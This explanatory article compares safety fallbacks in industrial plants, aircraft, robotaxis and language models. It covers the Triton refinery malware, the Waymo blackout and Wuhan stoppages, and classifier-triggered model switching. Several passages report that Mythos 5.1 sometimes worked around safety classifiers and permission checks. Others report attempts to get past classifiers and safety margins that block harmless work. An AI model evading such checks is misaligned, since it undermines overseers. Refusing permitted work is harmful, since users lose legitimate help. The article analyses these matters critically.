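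The first shutdown came in June. The specialists who supported the safety system did not recognise the failure as an attack, and the plant restarted. E&E News reports that analysts consider this a missed opportunity to find the intruders.

On 4 August, at 7:43 p.m., two emergency shutdown systems took part of the refinery offline. According to an excerpt in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, the engineers in the control room noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time the investigators searched more widely and found strange traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and eventually the malware.

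CircleID (2017) quotes FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, as finding that the safety controllers shut the process down after code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. Based on plant conditions alone, the trip looked spurious, but it was the right response because the plant could no longer rely on its safety system.

The intruders probably did not want a shutdown. Tripwire notes that they could have stopped the plant from the ordinary control system, which they could already access. Security Affairs quotes FireEye as assessing with moderate confidence that they shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. A US indictment similarly alleges that the software was meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees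 Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The indictment accuses a programmer at a Russian defence research institute and says the group later tried to break into a US company that ran similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations.

Triton is therefore not a clear case of an induced trigger, but the same access would allow one. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* explains that an attacker who controls a safety controller could make it shut the plant down needlessly or keep it from acting in real danger. A needless shutdown is expensive and attracts attention, as it did here. A disabled safety system is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed until the plant needs it.

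The June shutdown also shows the risk of dismissing an unexplained trip as a nuisance. Designers rightly try to make false triggers rare, but any that still occur may be the first sign of a fault or an intruder. If trips are frequent, engineers have little time to investigate each one and good reason to expect another harmless fault. Restarting too soon can also put people back in danger. WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World's "Most Murderous" Malware* (2019) reports that one investigator found it nerve-racking to deal with the malware in a plant that had already restarted.

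Jeffries and colleagues recommend separating the safety system from the plant's other networks, which the refinery had not done properly. They also advise operators to allow reprogramming only while making a legitimate change, and to set off an alarm whenever a controller enters a mode that allows it. Some protection should be mechanical. A pressure relief valve, for example, works without software, so nobody can disable it over a network.

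### What the records leave open about learned agents

Auto GCAS relies on well-understood physics. Engineers can predict how an F-16 will respond to a 5g pull, and the terrain on its map is fixed. Boilers are even simpler to model. Designers have no comparable equations for language-model agents, so they can't calculate the last safe moment to trigger a fallback.

Aircraft and industrial plants also have safe states that everyone can recognise. An aircraft climbing with its wings level has usually avoided hitting the ground, and a boiler is much safer once the gas is off. But the designers of Auto GCAS still had to list situations in which the recovery would be dangerous. Nobody could write a complete list for a language-model agent, which can do damage by stopping halfway through a task.

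The Cessna results suggest that known physics and a clear safe state are not enough to prevent false triggers if the task changes. The aircraft was easy to model and the ground was still the danger, but student pilots deliberately fly close to the ground far more often than the runway zones allowed for. Engineers had an unusually long time to adapt the F-16 system to its task, since development began in 1984 and the Air Force planned to deploy it in 2014. New language models come out every few months and users keep finding new tasks for them, so a false-trigger rate measured on last year's model and tasks may be badly out of date.

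We can also learn little from these records about how an agent changes when it trains with a fallback. Boilers don't learn, but pilots do, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively if they came to believe that Auto GCAS would always save them, perhaps using the arrows on the display to judge how close to the ground they could go. The interviews raise this human form of dependence only as a possibility. Pilots also have their own strong reason to stay away from the ground, whereas a learned agent has only the reasons it acquired in training.

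## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

A robotaxi's fallback happens on a street that other people are using, whereas hardly anyone outside the cockpit notices when Auto GCAS takes over an F-16. Hundreds of cars with the same software may also be driving nearby. In San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis stopped on the same evening and blocked traffic, and the same thing happened in Wuhan, China, in March 2026.

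### Asking, pulling over or stopping in lane

A driverless car has three main fallbacks. The mildest is remote confirmation, in which the car requests confirmation from a person in an operations centre that its plan is safe, and waits for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that remote staff at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, send the car a signal about the safest action but do not steer it, and it normally drives on by itself. If the car can't continue its trip, it can pull over, which requires driving a little longer. If it can't pull over safely, it stops in its lane.

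Engineers call the intended result of the last two a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this roughly as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system, which robotaxis use, has to reach this state without human help, while a Level 3 system can rely on a person who is ready to take over. The definition does not require the car to leave the road, so a stop in the middle lane can qualify.

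In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that J3016 should set a minimum for what counts as a fallback. If a car waiting for remote help just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3. Rules proposed in China go further than J3016. According to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), if the user fails to take over, the system would have to be able to change lanes and reach a place where it can stop without obstructing traffic.

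A stop that keeps one car safe may still endanger other traffic. A car that waits at a junction with dark traffic lights is very unlikely to drive into crossing traffic, and other drivers can usually go around it. But Fortune quotes a San Francisco resident who said his driver had to swerve through five Waymos crowding one junction. The earlier 0.1% threshold for stopping was calculated by counting a needless stop as 1 unit of harm and a crash as 1,000. If the stop blocks the last open lane and does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20/1,020, or about 2%. A car that uses only information about its own surroundings would stop at 0.1% in both cases.

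### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes also ask for remote confirmation before they cross. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

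Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more for which the company recorded a need for outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

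The city's records suggest that the trouble began earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. From about 3 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One ambulance on its way to a call met a stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo's suspension of the service stopped new trips, but the cars already in traffic still had to get off the street. The city received the most reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m.

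Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Smith also considered that the cars might have rejected the advice, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo attributes the problem to a backlog of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not adapted them to its current fleet.

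Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, reached a similar conclusion within days. He told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many of them at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo called the event a novel challenge, but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time. Cummings has the stronger case, since Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark traffic signals. The company had foreseen such signals but had not prepared for requests about them from hundreds of cars on the same evening.

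The cars also had no good second fallback. According to Waymo's filing, they wait until remote staff handle their requests, and the filing mentions no time limit after which they pull over instead. The Simplex proof assumes that the baseline controller is available in every cycle, but the robotaxis' fallback relied partly on staff shared by all the cars, so each request left less staff time for the others.

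### A queue with invented numbers

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose how many remote operators it has for its fleet, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 cars each send operators one question every two hours, and each reply takes an operator one minute. The operators receive 500 questions an hour, or 8.3 a minute, so about 8 operators are busy at any time. If each car sends a question every five minutes, they receive 200 questions a minute, and 200 operators are busy.

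If the company employs 20 people to answer the cars' questions, more than half of them are free on an ordinary day, and nothing suggests a shortage. In the blackout, they can answer 20 questions a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 50 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes, spends one getting its reply and waits for the other 45. Most of the fleet would be standing still within about ten minutes.

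| Operators | Driving time between questions | Wait before an operator responds | Cars moving at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 119 minutes | Almost none | 99% |
| 20 | 4 minutes | 45 minutes | 8% |
| 40 | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 16% |
| 200 | 4 minutes | None, if questions arrive evenly | 80% |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 9 minutes | 80% |

In the example, doubling the staff still leaves most cars stuck. Cutting each car's help requests to a tenth gets as many cars moving as hiring 180 more people would. The real evening was much milder, with about two long stops per car over 11 hours. But the example leaves out cars blocking each other, which makes real queues worse. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in the pictures from San Francisco, so a car might need help only because the one in front was still waiting for a response.

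### One answer for the whole fleet

Smith proposes treating the cars as parts of one system. An operator who can see the whole junction can free the car at the front first, even if its question came last. In the example, 20 people answer 1,200 questions an hour, nearly all about the same power cut. A single message to every car could make most of those questions unnecessary.

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send to remote staff. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing that cars in a marked region do not need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so it can act sooner.

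This should do more than trade false triggers for missed ones, because the mark gives the car new information. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the camera fails to see the light on one lit signal in 10,000, perhaps because of glare. A signal that looks dark is then really dark only about half the time, and it makes sense to ask someone. If the car knows that 90% of the signals in the district are out, the same observation is wrong only about once in 90,000 times. (These rates are invented too.)

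The drawback is that every car now relies on the same mark. If it stays on after the power returns, a car that fails to detect a red light will treat the junction as a four-way stop and drive on when its turn seems to come, and every other car in the district will be prone to the same error. Waymo has not published how often its cars misjudge a signal with or without the mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduces safety, or by how much.

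### Triggers that fire together

Average rates hide this kind of failure. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is needlessly stopped 0.1% of the time, so on average one car is stopped. If the stops are independent, the chance of finding ten or more cars stopped at a given moment is about one in nine million. But if all the stops have the same cause, the whole fleet might run for 999 hours without a needless stop and then stand still for one. The average is still one stopped car, so a regulator who sees only the rate per car cannot tell the two fleets apart.

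Like the boiler's sensors, the cars in a fleet can fail from a shared cause, such as a blackout, a software update, a lost network connection or a fault in the company's servers. This also matters for security, because someone who interfered with a shared connection might stop hundreds of cars, whereas putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi stops only one.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan when many of them stopped on a Tuesday evening. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars standing on elevated highways and in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

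The police have published little. According to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), they began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., and early the next day attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and said nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video from a Shanghai news outlet. The officer also said that the doors worked but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

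Baidu has published even less. Its customer service confirmed that the company had suspended robotaxi service across the city. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger describes seeing a message on the car's screen about a fault in the driving system, after which a customer service agent blamed the network. In Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026) of a call with investors in May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, mentions only "system and operational complexities" that emerge at larger scale, not the stoppage. City officials promised in April to publish their findings, but in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

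It therefore remains unknown whether a designed fallback stopped the cars. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that a communication or software fault set off a "safe stop". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written a hundred days later, states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers and this triggered a "minimal risk strategy". But The Next Web writes, also without a source, that the cars activated no emergency protocol.

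The blinking hazard lights and the message on the screen show that the cars still had power and some of their software was running. These signs fit a deliberate stop somewhat better than a complete breakdown, but a car whose driving software had crashed might show them too. At least 100 of the more than 1,000 cars in the city stopped, but that doesn't show whether the stops were deliberate, because nobody has reported how many cars were on the road at the time or how many kept driving.

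The answer would change what Baidu has to fix. If a lost connection triggered a designed stop, the trigger worked as intended but was a poor choice for cars that could probably still detect the road well enough to pull over. The fallback was worse, because it left people in the middle of a ring road at night. If the driving software itself failed, Baidu would need a separate, simpler controller that can still bring the car to the side of the road. Waymo had a different problem. Its cars could drive but were waiting for permission, so faster answers would have got most of them moving.

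### Permits and a new standard

China reacted more strictly than the United States. By late April it had stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits nationwide, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

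In the same month, China released its first binding safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, report that it takes effect in July 2027 and requires systems to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. According to a summary on Webull, it also regulates when a car must start a minimum risk strategy and how it carries it out. According to 凤凰网科技, the June draft required a car's on-board system to find a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails. That rule addresses San Francisco's problem as directly as Wuhan's suspected one. The stoppage may have made the rules stricter, but they build on a voluntary standard from 2024.

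San Francisco wants California regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman and Cummings want extra permit conditions for large fleets, and Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules should address. At the March hearing, however, it accepted that the city relies too much on emergency crews to move stalled cars. As of May 2026, the United States had only a draft federal safety law for autonomous vehicles, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

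### What the reports count

None of the published figures is a rate of false triggers. California counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. This count excludes needless emergency braking, which usually lasts a few seconds, and would also exclude a car that waited 90 seconds at every junction. Waymo says that some of its 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals, for instance when a car waited behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car really needed help. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would therefore not show how often a dark signal stopped a car.

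SFMTA found 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. That increase is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation. The true number is probably much higher, because the city's figures include only incidents that people noticed and reported, and staff in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports. A quarter of the incidents involved several cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city had records of at least four.

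In its summary of the March hearing, SFCTA wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, and it is nearly twice the number of cars in the fleet there. Neither Waymo's list of stops nor the city's list of obstructions includes missed triggers. For example, if a car crossed a dark junction when it should have waited, and nobody hit it, the event would not appear in either list.

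Calculating a false-trigger rate would require a record of the cause, length and location of every fallback, and a judgement on whether the car could have driven on safely. San Francisco has asked the commission to make public the number, length and location of long stops. Waymo voluntarily released its December totals but maintains that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

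## Language models that hand flagged requests to a weaker model

When a request looks dangerous, companies that run language models can pass it to a less capable model, which can usually still give a helpful answer. This fallback is milder than a robotaxi's, because a robotaxi that stops in its lane is no use to its passenger until it moves again. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced versions of the language model fallback in 2026.

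The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, available to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model is so capable in cybersecurity and biology that criminals could do serious damage with it. Fable therefore comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. At launch, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request they flagged. In Simplex terms, Fable is the advanced controller, the classifiers are the decision module and Opus is the baseline controller.

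### What happens to a flagged request

In Anthropic's apps, the switch works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*:

1. The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services.
2. If they flag something, Fable does not answer, or stops partway through its answer.
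3. The app runs the same request on an Opus model. It shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again.

Text that someone else wrote can therefore switch a user from Fable to a weaker model. A person who asks for a summary of a long report may not know that its appendix describes malware. Outsiders can also plant such text, as some malware authors have done.

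The model that takes over depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to the class below Fable.

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1, from September | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
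| Developing advanced language models | Weaker answers without notice, soon replaced by an Opus model | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 | No recommended fallback | Refusal |

Opus 5 is the baseline controller for Fable's biology questions, and its own classifiers pass risky cybersecurity requests down to Opus 4.8.

The conversation stays on the weaker model because the flagged text is still part of it and would probably set off the classifiers again. For developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API), the service sends later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that this avoids paying for attempts that would predictably fail. It also prevents chatter, much as the minimum time under the fallback does in Jäger's delivery robot. In the apps, users can return to Fable whenever they like,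 but the same text may trigger another switch. They can also turn off automatic switching, and then a flagged request pauses the conversation while they decide what to do.

Developers receive a refusal when a request is flagged unless they have enabled the fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) add in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if an application runs several agents, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to the weaker model.

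The fallback model can also be too overloaded to answer. The service then returns the refusal, so Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough fallback capacity for the refusals they expect. Waymo's remote staff were similarly overloaded during the San Francisco blackout.

### Who pays for a refusal

In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before any output. By September, it had started charging for these requests in three categories: biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards. Under the old rule, someone could test the classifiers thousands of times without paying for the blocked attempts.

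At Fable's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of attached files costs $1, ignoring discounts. Ten thousand blocked 500-token messages cost $50 in total. The charge alone is unlikely to stop a well-funded group that uses short messages, but every attempt also counts against the customer's usage limits.

Users are also charged when an innocent request is blocked in these categories. Anthropic chose them because it finds few false positives there, and it still doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks. Its support page refers to a low rate of false positives, while its developer documentation refers to a low volume, and neither gives figures. A low volume doesn't imply a low rate, because a category with few requests will have few false positives even if most of its blocks are mistakes.

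If the classifiers stop an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category, and also pays for the Opus answer at Opus rates. Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache.

### OpenAI's rerouting and extra checks

OpenAI used a similar fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's documentation, reports that high-risk requests went to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a user complained that this had happened without notice and posted a log in which GPT-5.2 was listed as the model that answered. Rerouting is a likely explanation given ThreatCluster's summary, but we can't tell from one log what caused the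 switch or how often it happened to others. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) tells users how to check which model is answering and advises them to report mistakes.

OpenAI describes a different procedure for the later GPT-5.6, in which a flagged request waits while an additional automated check runs. The answer then continues, or the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. Users may also get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently, so the user chooses whether to fall back.

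OpenAI's trigger also depends on past requests. If an account has recently sent many requests that looked risky, the extra checks may run on everything it sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including questions about unrelated subjects. Adding up weak evidence, as CUSUM does with sensor readings, can reveal a pattern that no single message shows, but a security professional's ordinary work may produce the same pattern.

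OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that API customers can temporarily lose access to the model after too much suspicious activity. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's activity may cause the whole organisation to lose access.

Both companies place fewer restrictions on verified professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies this by noting that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who wants to attack it. Verification adds information about the user that the trigger can't get from the request alone.

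### Weaker, but not verified

The first difference from Simplex is that the danger from a language model's answer depends on what a person later does with it. The same advice about growing a virus might help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A classifier may also stop Fable halfway through an answer, after the user has already read the first half.

The baseline controllers, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are also different because they are large language models that nobody has verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the results of about 720 simulated investigations of each model. Fallback made the system's behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the models that took over were less aligned, meaning more likely to act against the values Anthropic intended.

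The fallback is still useful because a less capable model can do less damage when misused. In Anthropic's tests on cybersecurity tasks, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. Opus 4.8 is already available to the public, so handing requests to it adds little new risk. It also has its own safeguards and may refuse the requests. Comparing two models gives a much weaker guarantee than the Simplex proof. The guarantee would mean little if Opus 4.8 were itself dangerous, and it doesn't cover requests that the classifiers miss.

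The Simplex proof also assumes that the advanced controller cannot bypass the decision module. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and a related kind of case made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. It could have done this without any training against the classifiers, so these cases are not clear evidence of learned avoidance.

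### What 5%, 8% and 35% measure

Published fallback rates for Fable 5 vary widely, mainly because they count different things. The first figure below comes from Anthropic, and the others from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch about independent tests of the model.

| What was counted | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| User sessions at launch | Under 5% |
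| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | About 8% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company | Nearly 100% |

How much a fallback lowers a model's test score depends on whether the tester counts the fallback model's answers. Vals AI scored Fable in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, the combined score was 93.18%, which put Fable in second place. When every refusal counted as a failure, Fable scored 55.56% and placed 94th. The difference of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly. If Opus was right about as often as the combined system, Fable refused about 40% of the questions.

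Scores with and without the fallback are both useful. The score with the fallback shows what a person gets in Anthropic's apps, and the score without it shows what a developer gets if they don't turn it on. Evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records a refusal unless testers name a fallback model.

When a fallback works well, scores may not show how often it is needed. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The loss was larger on Agents' Last Exam, where Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks in which Opus took over, although these may have been harder. The reported combined rate was 22.0%, but it would have been about 21% if Opus had taken over in 35% of the tasks, so the figures probably don't all cover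 the same tasks.

None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that trigger a fallback. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sessions involve a fallback, a rate of 5%, and the classifiers catch every dangerous session. If 20 sessions are dangerous, 480 of the 9,980 harmless sessions have a needless fallback, so the false-positive rate is 4.8%. If 400 are dangerous, it is about 1%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because real misuse is rare. A fallback rate also doesn't count dangerous requests that the classifiers miss.

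The *System Card* defines false positives as flagged uses that the classifier is not intended to block. The classifier is meant to flag a vaccine researcher's ordinary professional question about a virus, so Anthropic does not count that flag as a false positive. It is still a false trigger in the sense used for cars and boilers, because Fable's answer would have done no harm. Anthropic could lower its false-positive rate by widening the list of subjects it means to block, and users would notice no improvement.

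### A safety margin made of harmless requests

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first, which includes requests for ransomware, is always prohibited. The second includes attacking a system to test its defences, which is legitimate with the owner's permission but dangerous without it. Fable blocks these requests too, at least until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users. The third group carries less risk and includes requests such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Fable allows many of these but blocks a large fraction. The fourth is ordinary work such as debugging, which Anthropic doesn't intend to block, although some of it sets off the classifiers.

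Many of the blocks in the last two groups are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's. It works like the extra 10 metres that protected the braking car on wet roads. Someone who slightly tricks the classifiers may get an answer to a request inside the margin, but not one that would help with an attack.

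A mild fallback also makes a wide margin more practical, because each false alarm does less harm. Suppose misuse does 10,000 units of harm, refusing a harmless request does 10, and answering it with a weaker model does 1. To minimize expected harm, the company should refuse a request if the probability of misuse is above about 0.1%, but hand it to the weaker model if the probability is above about 0.01%. The threshold for the fallback can be ten times lower, provided that the weaker model prevents the harm.

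On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic suspended both models. It found in tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same things, but it still trained a stricter classifier. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

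The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more. It does say that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so the new classifier probably added little direct protection in return for the extra false triggers. The change may have been more about restoring confidence in the safeguards.

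Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, but later narrowed the restriction. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August, it reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now answer questions about symptoms or lab results, for example, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

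This figure is better evidence about false triggers than the overall fallback rate. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants it to catch, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally fires on dangerous content, but its announcement doesn't include the rate of missed triggers. The improvement applies only to biology. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 43%.

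Anthropic moved the boundary again in September with Fable 5.1. It kept a wide margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, but allowed it to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. The *System Card* reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5.

### How a second classifier reduces refusals

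A better classifier can reduce both false and missed triggers, but running a large one on every request takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first solution, which used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the classifiers also increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

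*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced this with a two-stage cascade. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

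The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it block anything. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system would have refused 50. If the probe had decided alone at the same threshold, it would have refused all 5,500.

The second check also saves compute, because its classifier examines only 5.5% of the traffic. The researchers had also reduced the compute that classifier needs by about two-thirds. The whole system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of their earlier design, in which one large classifier read every exchange.

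| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of messages and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% and describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. However, in the January paper, a system of the older type refused 0.073% of requests. The new system refuses about a third fewer than that. The saving in computation is much larger than this reduction and less open to question.

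The evidence that the new system is harder to defeat is weaker than it appears from the table. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers and questions also changed between experiments.

The cascade works partly because the probe's score is an average over many word fragments, so a single suspicious word is less likely to trigger it, as with a persistence test. The probe and the separate classifier also make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do, which makes them more useful together, like dissimilar channels in an aircraft. But the second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the probe needs a low threshold to miss fewer dangerous ones.

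Fable 5.1 uses the same two-stage design for cybersecurity, but its fallback rate isn't comparable with the 0.05% in the January paper. That paper covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable's classifiers cover far more subjects. The paper also counted single requests rather than sessions. If a session contains 20 requests and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, about 1% of sessions have at least one. A two-stage design also can't prevent fallbacks that the company intends.

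### The dispute over broad triggers

Anthropic mainly argues that broad triggers let it release the model sooner. It says waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and in the rest an answer from Opus was better than a refusal. Anthropic also believes that misuse in biology could be catastrophic enough to justify many needless fallbacks for each one that prevents harm. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew some benign requests would be blocked at first and was working to improve the safeguards.

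The strength of this argument depends on which users lose access to Fable, and how often. An average of 5% could mean that everyone loses it occasionally, or that a few professions lose it almost all the time. The results from Vals AI suggest that biologists and security specialists were close to the second case at launch. Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research, although it presents faster medical research as one of the model's greatest benefits. Verified access can help these users only after Anthropic has approved them.

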